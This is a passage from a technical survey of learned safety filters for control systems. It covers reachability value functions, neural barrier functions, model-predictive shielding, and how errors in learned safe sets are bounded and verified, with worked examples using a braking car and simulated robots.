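Another option is to discount the time of failure instead of the margin. *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Viability Problems* (Coquelin, Martin and Munos, 2007) defines the value of a state as λ^τ, where τ is the longest time for which any control can keep the system in K. This value is zero exactly when the system can stay in K forever, so the discount does not move the kernel's boundary. Because a fitted function is rarely exactly zero, the paper accepts every state whose value is below a threshold. In its two-variable example, λ was 0.95 per step and the threshold was 0.01. Even with perfect fitting, that rule accepts states from which the system must fail after 90 steps.

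*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the worst margin with a running cost accumulated along the trajectory. It proves that the resulting value is negative exactly on the strict backward reachable tube.

### Learning the value from experience

Reinforcement learning applies the discounted update to recorded transitions instead of sweeping over all states. A network Q(x, u) estimates the value of taking action u in state x. For each recorded step from x to x⁺, the program computes the target

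y = (1 − λ) l(x) + λ min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x⁺, u′) }

and adjusts the network so that Q(x, u) moves towards y. This requires the margin of each visited state but no equations of motion. It does require experience of failures and near-failures, so training usually takes place in a simulator. The state x can also be a latent state computed from camera images, although the value is then only as informative as the encoder.

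If actions are continuous, the program cannot compare them all to find the maximum, so a second network, the actor, learns to propose the best one. After training, the actor can serve as the backup policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert, explains that the contraction guarantees that such learning converges to the unique solution. This guarantee assumes that each state's value is stored separately, but adjusting a neural network at one state also changes its output at others.

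The learned value may also describe something other than the kernel. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the safe set of a particular policy is in general only part of the kernel. A mediocre actor therefore makes the filter more restrictive, provided the value estimate is accurate. Randomness makes the filter less restrictive, because their equation averages the next value over possible outcomes. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.4, and the action counts as safe.

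Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, tested the discounted method on a simulated walking humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They pushed the robot off balance or sent obstacles towards it, then trained networks on the recorded results to predict whether its existing controller would later fail. The standard one-step method labelled as safe 49% of the states that led to failure on flat ground, and about 60% on rough terrain and in the collision task.

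In the one-step method, a fall many steps ahead affects a state's target only through a long chain of estimates. Chen and colleagues instead compute each target from the worst margin observed over a random number of steps, 100 on average. This reduced the false-safe rates to 0.2% on flat ground, 6.5% on rough terrain and 6.1% in the collision task. When they used a single step and removed the discount, the rates rose again to between 47% and 60%. The main cause of the errors was therefore the short horizon rather than the discount.

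On recordings from a real robot, the longer-horizon method still mislabelled 20% of unsafe states in the balance task and 31% in the collision task, compared with 45% and 72% for the one-step method. These networks evaluate a fixed controller, so they estimate that controller's safe set rather than the viability kernel.

### Training on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

When the equations of motion are known, a network can learn the value function without any recorded trajectories. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network V̂(x, t) to satisfy the variational inequality of the previous section,

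min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0.

The program picks random states and times, differentiates the network to get ∂V̂/∂t and ∇V̂, and computes H from them. The left-hand side is then the residual, which is zero for the exact solution. The training loss combines the average size of the residual with a penalty for departing from the final condition V(x, T) = l(x).

For the braking car, suppose the network ignores speed and outputs V̂ = d. This satisfies the final condition, and l − V̂ is zero. But H is −v, because the distance shrinks at rate v whatever the brakes do at that instant. At 10 m/s the residual is −10, so training lowers the value of fast states at earlier times.

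The constant −100 is a problem here too, because all its derivatives are zero, so it satisfies the inequality and violates only the final condition. DeepReach therefore starts training near the final time T, where the correct values are known, and gradually extends it to earlier times. Because the loss contains gradients, the network uses sine functions, which have smooth derivatives, instead of the more common piecewise linear units.

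The method needs a formula for the dynamics and a fast way to find the best control and the worst disturbance at each sampled point. This search is easy for many vehicles because the control enters the equations linearly, so its best value is at one of its limits.

### Neural control barrier functions

A filter based on the value function can allow any action until the state reaches the boundary. A control barrier function B also limits how fast the state may approach it. B must be negative on the failure set, and from every state where B is at least zero, some action must satisfy

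dB/dt ≥ −αB.

The limit on how fast B can fall shrinks as B approaches zero, and at zero B cannot fall. The set where B is at least zero is therefore controlled invariant, under the usual smoothness conditions.

For the car, let B = d − v²/(2a), with a = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. If the car brakes at rate b, then dB/dt = −v + vb/a, so the condition requires b to be at least a(1 − αB/v). At 10 m/s, the car may coast when it is 20 m from the wall, but it must brake at 2.5 m/s² when it is 15 m away, 4 m/s² at 12 m and the full 5 m/s² at 10 m. The filter brakes earlier and more gently than one that waits until the car reaches the boundary.

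Finding a valid B by hand is difficult for complicated machines, so engineers train neural networks to represent it. A typical loss penalizes three things: a non-negative output at a sampled failure state, a negative output at a state known to be safe, and a violation of the rate condition at a sampled state. Training therefore requires labelled examples and a model of the dynamics to compute dB/dt. The learned set can be any controlled invariant set within K and may be much smaller than the kernel, though the safe examples push it to expand.

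Training checks the rate condition only at sampled states, but the guarantee requires it at every state in the set. Chen and colleagues note that a learned barrier function therefore needs separate verification. If the condition fails somewhere, the system may reach a state where no available action satisfies it.

### Learning a filter during exploration

Most of these methods assume access to a model, or to a simulator in which failure does no harm. Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele and colleagues, is for cases where the program must learn the dynamics, a filter and a task controller together. It is named after Dyna, an older design in which a program learns partly from experience simulated with its own model.

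In each iteration, the program first trains seven networks to predict the next state from the data collected so far. Where their predictions disagree, the data are too sparse to trust the model. The program then trains the filter entirely inside the model and treats entering any region where the networks disagree as a failure. Finally, it trains the task controller with the filter in place, using both the model and 40,000 steps in the real environment. The data from those steps enlarge the region where the model is reliable, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

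The filter network divides the space of actions with a plane and permits only the actions on one side. For a machine with two motors, the plane is a straight line across a square. The network outputs a vector whose direction sets the orientation of the cut and whose length, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the space it removes. During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that stays safe and within the well-known region, and −100 for leaving, which ends the episode. A penalty on the vector's length discourages needless restrictions.

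A discount of 0.99 gives the rewards an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Eisele and colleagues prove that the resulting value gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. The maximum value is 100, and a state with a value of 90 has an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps. The proof applies to the exact value, but the program has only a learned estimate.

Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the first, which has four state variables and one action, a cart must carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. The second is a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six actions. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods it was compared with, and at most one failure per seed on the cart task. It earned the highest reward of the safe methods on the cart and roughly tied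 with the best of them on the walker. A method with no safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks.

Those failure counts exclude the initial data used to train the first model, before any filter exists. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker without any safety constraints. The competing methods received the same number of uncounted steps. On a real walking robot, an operator would have to get that data another way, such as from the logs of an existing controller.

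In ablation tests, the network failed to learn a reliable filter on either task when it output the coefficients of the plane directly. Failures increased when training no longer started extra episodes from states shortly before earlier failures, or from high-reward runs, so the filter's accuracy depends heavily on which states the training data contain.

### Learning how to return to a known safe region

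For many machines, engineers already know a small region where a simple controller works, such as the states in which a pendulum is almost upright. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, divide the kernel into such a region, the target set, and a reach-avoid set, from which a policy can return the system to the target without failing on the way. The program has to learn only how to return to the target. This decomposition would miss any state in the kernel from which the system could stay safe but never reach the target.

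The value function has an extra term for arrival. If m(x) is at least zero inside the target, it satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max( m(x), max over u, min over w, of V(f(x, u, w)) ) }.

A state has a non-negative value if it is acceptable now and either lies in the target or can reach it. Li and colleagues add a discount, prove that this makes the update a contraction, and train one network each for the value, the returning policy and the worst disturbance.

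The networks alone provide no guarantee, so the filter tests every proposed action. It predicts what happens if the system takes the action and then follows the learned policy for 25 steps. It also computes a feedback correction and a bound on how far disturbances could push the system off the predicted path. If every path within that bound satisfies the constraints and ends in the target, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed. If an initial plan passes, the system stays safe as long as the model and the disturbance bounds are correct, even if poor networks cause the filter to reject more actions.

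On a simulated pendulum with two state variables, the resulting safe set was very close to the maximal one computed on a grid. The test took 0.14 seconds on average, compared with 5.2 seconds for a method that optimizes the whole path from scratch. That is still almost three times the 0.05-second control step, so this implementation was too slow to control the pendulum in real time.

### Average error and worst error

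Neural value functions are usually trained to reduce an average error. For reinforcement learning, Eisele and colleagues write this as the squared error in the value, weighted by how often each state and action occurs in training. But a filter depends on the sign of the value near the kernel's boundary, and that region may make up only a small part of the data.

Suppose a learned value function for the braking car is exact at 99% of the training states and 2 m too high at the other 1%. Its mean squared error is 0.04 m², so its root-mean-square error is 0.2 m. If that 1% consists of the states in which the car is less than 2 m short of its stopping distance, the filter accepts all of them, and the car hits the wall from every one.

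Such states can be much more common in use than in training, because the fastest way to complete a task often runs along the boundary. In the cart task of Eisele and colleagues, the goal is at position 4.1 and the track ends at 4.8, so a good controller approaches the limit at speed and brakes late.

A guarantee needs a bound on the largest error at any state. Coquelin and colleagues show that if fitting the function adds an error of at most e at any state in each round, the bound on the final error approaches e/(1 − λ). For a wastewater treatment model with four variables, they used λ = 0.999, which makes this limit 1,000e. If the final error is at most ε everywhere, the states with a value up to ε form a set that contains the kernel and extends beyond it by at most (2ε/C)^(1/p). The constants C and p describe how quickly the value rises outside the kernel. With p = 2, which they call typical,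 halving this distance requires cutting ε to a quarter.

The residual in DeepReach has a similar limitation. Even if it stays below 0.1 m/s at every state and time, the value can be wrong by 0.4 m after a horizon of four seconds. Training does not guarantee this bound, because it measures the residual only at sampled points. Engineers therefore have to estimate or bound the worst error separately, and repair the learned function where the error is too large.

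## How errors in the learned kernel become safety violations

A learned value function V̂ can be wrong in two directions. A false-safe error makes the filter allow an action after which failure is unavoidable, and a false-unsafe error makes it block a harmless action. To isolate the effects of these errors, suppose the filter knows the exact state and dynamics, so that V̂ is the only source of error.

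A false-unsafe error reduces performance somewhat, but the machine is still inside the viability kernel and the filter can allow the next action. A false-safe error takes the machine out of the kernel, and the machine will then fail even if the filter judges every later action correctly.

Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how often errors in the value function led to safety violations in simulation. For a car with adaptive cruise control, they computed the kernel on a grid and then perturbed the value function near part of the kernel's boundary. When the filter used the perturbed function, 51% of test runs failed, although all started in states the function labelled safe. They also trained a neural barrier function for a quadcopter with four state variables. It labelled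 31.5% of the grid as safe, while the largest controlled invariant set they found on that grid covered only 21.7%. Between 53% and 66% of the ten-second flights became unsafe, depending on which controller was being filtered. This was a hard test, because they chose controllers that fail on every flight without a filter.

### A margin for the worst error

Suppose V̂(x) differs from V(x) by at most ε at every state, a bound that engineers estimate from samples or, for some networks, prove. If V̂(x) ≥ ε, then

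V(x) ≥ V̂(x) − ε ≥ 0,

so x lies in the kernel. A filter that requires V̂ ≥ ε instead of V̂ ≥ 0 therefore makes no false-safe errors.

Requiring V̂ ≥ ε prevents false-safe errors but causes more false-unsafe ones. Only states with V ≥ 2ε are certain to pass, because there V̂ ≥ V − ε ≥ ε. For the braking car with ε = 0.5 m, the filter refuses every state outside the kernel, but it may also refuse states with up to 1 m to spare. At 10 m/s, it intervenes somewhere between 10 and 11 m from the wall.

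Designers can raise the threshold further, which makes the safe set more conservative (*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, 2024). For comparison, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) includes a rule that accepts a state only if a simulated quadcopter could not reach any obstacle within one second, whatever it did. The rule never causes a collision, but it accepted 35% of known safe states in rooms with few obstacles and 3% in crowded ones.

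The threshold ε is enough for the car, because full braking is known to be the best response and V does not fall while the car brakes fully. On a more complicated machine, the fallback is usually learned too.

### What a learned fallback can lose

A typical learned filter estimates the action value Q̂(x, u) and replaces any action it rejects with the one that has the highest Q̂. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), for example, a single reinforcement-learning run produces both the action value and the fallback policy, so they share errors.

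Let Q̂ be within ε of the true Q everywhere. Let u* be the action that is really best at x, and û the action with the highest learned value. Then

Q(x, û) ≥ Q̂(x, û) − ε ≥ Q̂(x, u*) − ε ≥ Q(x, u*) − 2ε = V(x) − 2ε.

The outer two inequalities use the error bound, and the middle one holds because û has the highest learned value. Since Q(x, û) is the smaller of the current margin l(x) and the value of the next state, the next state's value is at least V(x) − 2ε. One step can therefore lower the true value by up to 2ε, because the network may overestimate a worse action by ε and underestimate the best one by ε.

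These losses can add up. With a margin of 1 and ε = 0.05, each step can reduce the margin by 0.1, so the guarantee lasts for 10 steps, or one second for a filter that acts ten times a second. A guarantee for 1,000 steps would need a margin of 100.

The car shows how such a loss can arise. It is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and full braking at 5 m/s² would stop it with 1 m to spare. If it brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead for a tenth of a second, it loses about 0.098 m of that margin. Suppose Q̂ is 0.05 m too high for braking at 4.5 m/s² and 0.05 m too low for any harder braking. The weaker braking then looks slightly better, so the fallback chooses it. As the car slows down, errors of the same size can make even weaker braking look best. In the worst case, errors of no more than 0.05 m make the car lose 0.1 m at every step, use up its margin after ten steps, and hit the wall at about 2.8 m/s.

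Jang and Xiao observed the same kind of gap in a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables, flying among dozens of spheres in a large room. They trained a DeepReach network for this room with a budget meant for much smaller rooms. From all but 0.7% of the states that the network accepted as safe, at least one of about a thousand trial control sequences avoided every obstacle for a second. The accepted set was therefore nearly correct, but the network's own safety policy was poor at keeping the quadcopter in it. When the quadcopter followed that policy, it collided from 13% of the accepted states.

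A filter's accuracy at labelling states is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that a trained action-value function alone is not suitable for rigorous certification. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter of this type, describes its learned safety values as a practical estimate.

### Consistency instead of accuracy

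A value function can be very inaccurate and still make a safe filter. The function W = d − v²/6 is nonnegative where the car can stop before the wall by braking at 3 m/s², which is a smaller set than the true kernel. At 20 m/s, W is almost 27 m below the true value, yet a filter that uses it never lets the car hit the wall.

W is safe because it never exceeds the present margin l and, wherever it is at least zero, its own fallback action keeps it from falling. If the filter starts the fallback in a state with W ≥ 0, then W stays at zero or above, and so does l. This holds regardless of W's error relative to V.

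Jang and Xiao train a network for these properties. Its output is a smoothed version of the present margin minus a nonnegative quantity, which satisfies the first property up to the smoothing. The training loss targets the second property by penalizing every sampled state at which W would fall even under the best control. Another loss term pushes W upwards so that the network does not reject everything. The program also searches for obstacle arrangements that violate the condition and retrains on them.

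DeepReach penalizes both positive and negative residuals of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Jang and Xiao prove that this favours false-safe errors when there are no disturbances. A continuous function can satisfy the equation everywhere except at its kinks and still be the wrong solution. Every such wrong solution that meets the correct final condition lies above V, so it can label unsafe states as safe.

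Jang and Xiao compared the two kinds of training on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. With the two-sided loss, the network missed 0.69% of the safe states, but it also accepted some unsafe ones, and up to 0.14% of runs ended in a collision. With the one-sided loss, it missed 0.89% of the safe states, and the tests found no unsafe states that it accepted and no collisions. The extra 0.2 percentage points are a small drawback, but the network missed far more safe states in crowded scenes, where the method merges neighbouring obstacles into larger ones. With eight obstacles, it accepted only 86% of the safe states. Jang and Xiao acknowledge that this training, like other training on sampled states, gives no formal guarantee.

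Tonkens and colleagues instead make a learned function consistent after training. Their program applies the grid update of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to states near the learned boundary and lowers the value wherever the best control cannot keep it from falling. It then moves on to neighbouring states until no values change. This leaves the largest controlled invariant part of the learned set, up to the accuracy of the grid. For the four-variable quadcopter, the share of unsafe flights fell from 53–66% to just over 4%. The remaining failures probably come from the coarse grid, since recomputing the whole kernel on the same grid still left 2.0–2.4% of flights unsafe.

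### Barrier functions that regain lost margin

Even a network trained for consistency will be inconsistent at some states. If its value can drop by a small amount e at every step, the drops add up, as they do with the 2ε error. A control barrier function can limit the total drop, because its condition requires the value to rise once it is below zero.

In discrete time, the barrier condition is B(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)B(x), with α between 0 and 1, so B may lose at most a fraction α of its value per step. Suppose the learned function and its controller achieve only

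B(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)B(x) − e.

Then the set of states with B ≥ −e/α is invariant. If B(x) ≥ −e/α, the next value is at least

−(1 − α)e/α − e = −e/α.

With e = 0.02 and α = 0.1, B never falls below −0.2. At B = −0.2, the exact condition requires B to rise by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, just enough to cancel the shortfall. The table gives the lowest value B can reach starting from zero, with this recovery and without it (α = 0).

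| Steps | α = 0 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −0.13 |
| 100 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | −20 | −0.2 |

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this result for controllers that act on a learned latent state, where e comes from the latent model's error.

The designer must ensure that every state with B ≥ −0.2 is in the constraint set, for example by training B on a failure set with a buffer around it. The bound e must also hold throughout this larger set, including the strip where B is negative. A larger α makes the strip narrower, but the filter then intervenes later and more abruptly.

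The recovery needs spare control authority, and the exact value function leaves none. Just outside the kernel, failure is unavoidable and no action can raise V. A barrier function must therefore describe a smaller set. For the car, B = d − v²/8 assumes braking at only 4 of the available 5 m/s², so at 10 m/s it requires a distance of 12.5 m instead of 10 m. With that reserve, full braking for a tenth of a second at that speed raises B by about 0.24 m.

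Control theorists call this kind of tolerance input-to-state safety. A wrong fallback action is the right action plus a disturbance. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defines a set as input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the size of the disturbance, stays invariant under bounded disturbances of this kind. When the barrier condition has a constant rate, the extra margin is the effect of the disturbance divided by the rate, which is the continuous-time form of e/α.

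One of their examples shows that a safe controller can lack this property. A number x must stay at or below 2, and it changes at the rate −x + x²u. With u = 0, x shrinks towards zero from any positive start. But if an error adds 1 to the control when x = 2, the rate becomes −2 + 4 = 2, and x grows without limit. Kolathaya and Ames replace u = 0 with u = −x², which pushes back harder as x grows. Their bound then guarantees that x stays at or below 2.25 for errors of up to 1.

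*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that input-to-state safety in general guarantees only that the state stays in the enlarged set, not the original one. A robot whose constraint set ends exactly at a wall could therefore touch the wall even though the theorem holds. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same definition for humanoid robots whose joints do not exactly apply the commanded inputs.

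### Simulating the backup policy

If the filter has an accurate model, it can test the backup policy directly instead of relying on a learned value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) calls a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, avoids failure for H steps and ends in a terminal set. This set must lie within the constraint set, and the backup policy must keep the system inside it. For the braking car, the terminal set contains the states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall.

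A system that starts in the recoverable set stays there under the backup policy. Suppose x is recoverable, and one step of the backup policy leads to x⁺. From x⁺ the system continues along the same path, so it avoids failure for the remaining H − 1 steps and reaches the terminal set. The next step keeps it there, completing H steps from x⁺, so x⁺ is also recoverable.

Model-predictive shielding uses this fact to filter any controller. At each step, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by H steps of the backup policy. If the simulation avoids failure and ends in the terminal set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy for that step. In both cases the next state is recoverable, so a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe forever. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) and *Dynamic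 Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) build on the same inductive argument.

The backup policy can be a neural network, because the simulation tests what the policy does, including its mistakes. In the car example, simulating the learned fallback from 11 m would have shown the car hitting the wall, so the filter would have rejected that state and intervened earlier. Errors in the learned policy thus become false-unsafe errors.

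Those errors can still reduce performance, because a weak backup policy makes the filter intervene much earlier than necessary. A short horizon also shrinks the recoverable set. With ten steps per second and H = 20, the simulation covers two seconds, and full braking can stop the car in that time only if it is travelling at 10 m/s or less. The filter would then never let the car exceed 10 m/s, even on a kilometre of open road. A longer horizon removes this limit but takes proportionally more computation at every step.

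Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that must move to the right while balancing a pole. Over 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned controller was safe even without a shield, and the shield only reduced its reward. Over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the controller visited without the shield were safe, while all of those it visited with the shield were. When Bastani removed the part of the backup policy that brings the cart back to rest from a distance, the system stayed safe but barely moved, because it could not leave the terminal set.

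These results assume known, noise-free dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The filter surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. It allows an action only if all the ellipsoids avoid failure states and the last one fits inside the terminal set. Violations occurred early in training, before the models were well calibrated, but not at the end.

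On one of the obstacle courses, Goodall's shielded controller earned an average reward of 22.9 without violations. A method that only penalizes violations earned 34.2, but its safety probability was zero. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the shield was far more restrictive and overrode the controller at every step. The robot collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps and nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the simple linear backup controller and the small terminal set in which it can keep the robot.

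### Small error rates over many steps

A filter without a worst-case guarantee may still be right almost every time. Suppose each step carries an independent chance of 0.001 that a false-safe error takes the machine out of the kernel. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

At ten steps per second, a filter that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of making a fatal error within 100 seconds. To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate per step must be at most about 0.00001. False-unsafe errors at the original rate would only interrupt the controller, about once every 100 seconds.

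Goodall's guarantee holds even if failures at different steps are not independent, because it uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. For the hopping robot, a budget of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps adds up to 0.1, so the theorem guarantees at least 90% safety. With any constant budget, the sum eventually exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Goodall therefore also allows budgets that shrink over time in proportion to 1/(t + 1)², whose sum stays finite however long the machine runs. If the total is limited to 0.1, the thousandth step gets a budget of about 10⁻⁸, so the filter must become increasingly cautious.

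Errors in a learned kernel usually cluster in particular regions of the state space, so the failure rate depends on how often the controller steers the machine into those regions. Tonkens and colleagues tested the same learned barrier function with two controllers on a quadcopter with six state variables. With a neural controller, 2.3% of flights became unsafe, compared with 57.3% with a standard linear controller.

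## Checking a learned kernel by sampling, calibration and proof

A margin of ε protects the machine only if V̂ never exceeds the true value by more than ε, and the training loss does not measure the largest error. Engineers can test V̂ at random states to estimate how common errors are, or they can analyse the network's formulas to prove that V̂ satisfies the safety condition everywhere.

### Testing random states

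An engineer draws a random state from the claimed kernel, the set where V̂ ≥ 0, and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulated system enters the failure set, the state counts as a violation. If violations make up a share p of the claimed kernel, n independent draws contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the share of violations p is 0.001 or more, the probability of finding none in n draws is at most 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 10⁻⁶ at n = 13,809. An engineer who finds no violation in 13,809 draws can conclude, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that p is below 0.001.

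The number of draws does not depend on the number of state variables, so the test needs no more for a drone than for the braking car. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of draws, but showing that p is below 0.0001 takes ten times as many. The test is also conservative in one respect, because it counts as failures some states that a better backup policy could have kept safe.

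Scenario optimization uses such samples to choose a set as well as to test one. It replaces the infinitely many constraints of an optimization problem with a random sample of them, and bounds the share of the original constraints that the solution can violate. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses it to find a threshold on V̂ for networks trained with DeepReach. The program draws N states with learned values above the current threshold and simulates the network's own policy from each. If any run fails, it raises the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and draws a new batch. It stops when a batch has no failures. Each new threshold needs a new batch because it excludes every failure in the old one by construction.

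Their theorem requires

N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1),

where β is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. With p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 75,683 states per batch, about twice what the direct calculation needs.

For three simulated cars that must avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables, the threshold removed 26% of the set that the network had labelled safe. Lin and Bansal then tested a million more states from the remaining set, and about five of them failed. For a single car avoiding a circular obstacle, the threshold was just below zero, so the network had labelled slightly too few states safe and the safe set could grow.

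A single failure far above the others can force the threshold up and discard a large part of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If k of N draws fail, the violating share is at most p with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true share of failures is p. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ. Allowing one failure raises the number of draws needed in the earlier example from 13,800 to about 16,700. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set from 56% to 81% of the state space.

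They also retrained each network to predict the margin that its own policy reaches in simulation, and penalized overestimates 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. The table gives the share of the state space they could then certify with at most one violation in 10,000 states.

| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
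| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| The same rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original network's policy was safe from many states, but no threshold on the network met the standard because the network ranked the states poorly.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from observed errors. For each calibration state xᵢ, let the score sᵢ be the learned value minus the smallest margin that the backup policy reaches in simulation. A positive score means that the learned value overestimates this margin.

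The lemma concerns n calibration scores and the score sₙ₊₁ of a new case. It assumes that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Choose an error level δ, let k be (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest calibration score. Then

P(sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ.

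To prove this, we sort all n + 1 scores from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random. The scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions, and it is among the first k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. When it is among the first k, at most k − 1 calibration scores come before it, so the k-th smallest calibration score, q, comes after it and is at least as large.

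Suppose nine calibration states for the braking car give scores of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 m. For δ = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest score, 0.4 m. A new score exceeds 0.4 m only if it ranks ninth or tenth among the ten scores, which has probability 0.2. A filter that requires V̂ ≥ 0.4 m therefore has at most a 20% chance of accepting a new random state from which the backup policy fails. For δ = 0.05, k would be 10, so nine scores are too few. The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration cases, or 999 for δ = 0.001.

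The proof uses no property of the network or the dynamics, so engineers can also apply the lemma to errors in a state estimate or to a filter that acts on latent states.

The 20% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An engineer has only one calibration set, which may happen to give a threshold that is too low. With nine independent scores and k = 8, the threshold has about a 20% chance of covering fewer than 70% of new cases. With 999 scores and the same δ, coverage almost always lies between 76% and 84%.

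For independent scores without ties, the coverage follows a beta distribution. Lin and Bansal use this to turn the average guarantee into one that holds with a stated confidence, and they get the same formula that scenario optimization gives. They prove more generally that split conformal prediction, the version with a separate calibration set, reduces to a scenario problem. Running both methods on the same samples therefore adds no evidence.

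Averaging over cases can also hide a group in which the filter is always wrong. Suppose one road in 20 is slippery and V̂ treats every road as dry. At 10 m/s, V̂ is exact on dry roads and 15 m too high on slippery ones. With δ = 0.1 and a large calibration set, q will almost always be zero, because about 95% of the scores are zero. The guarantee still holds, but the filter overestimates the margin on every slippery road.

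The accepted states are one such group. If a filter accepts 10% of all states and δ is 0.05, up to half of the accepted states could be violations without contradicting the lemma. Testing states drawn only from the claimed kernel avoids this problem.

Calibrating each group separately gives a guarantee for each group, if the filter can recognize the groups and each has enough samples. Lin and Bansal (2022) deliberately undertrained a network for the single car, and most of its violations occurred near one heading. A common threshold shrank the safe set at every heading. When they sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and gave each group its own threshold, the safe set grew by 35%. No finite sample can extend the guarantee to every individual state, because a random draw almost never selects any particular state.

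### Proving the barrier condition

A verifier proves an inequality for all the states in a region at once. For a control barrier function B, it must show that B is negative at every failure state and that, everywhere else, either B is negative or some available action satisfies the rate condition. The second condition exempts states where B is negative because verifiers usually work on boxes, and a valid barrier function may violate the rate condition in the parts of a box outside its safe set. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the verifier needs to compare only the extreme actions.

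A satisfiability solver searches for a state that violates the condition. If it proves that none exists, the barrier function is valid. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that these solvers scale poorly, partly because they make little use of the parallel computing power of graphics processors.

Their own verifier combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Bound propagation bounds each operation in the network above and below by linear functions. For example, a common network unit outputs max(0, y), and if y ranges from −1 to 3, the line ¾(y + 1) is never below the output. The verifier combines these bounds through all the layers into one linear lower bound for the whole expression. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. If this minimum is positive, the expression is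 positive everywhere in the box.

If the lower bound is not positive, the true function may still be positive and the bound too loose to show it. Branch-and-bound then splits the box and computes a new bound on each part, where straight lines fit the function more closely.

Suppose the verifier must prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for all x between 0 and 2. The true minimum is 0.05, at x = 0.5. A tangent to x² never lies above it, and the tangent at the midpoint, x = 1, gives x² ≥ 2x − 1. The expression is therefore at least x − 0.7, but this bound is negative at x = 0, so the first attempt is inconclusive. After splitting the range at 1, the tangents at 0.5 and 1.5 give a lower bound of 0.05 on both halves, which completes the proof. Simple interval arithmetic would bound x² and −x separately, as if x could take different values in the two terms, so it would have to cut the range near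 0.5 into pieces narrower than 0.05.

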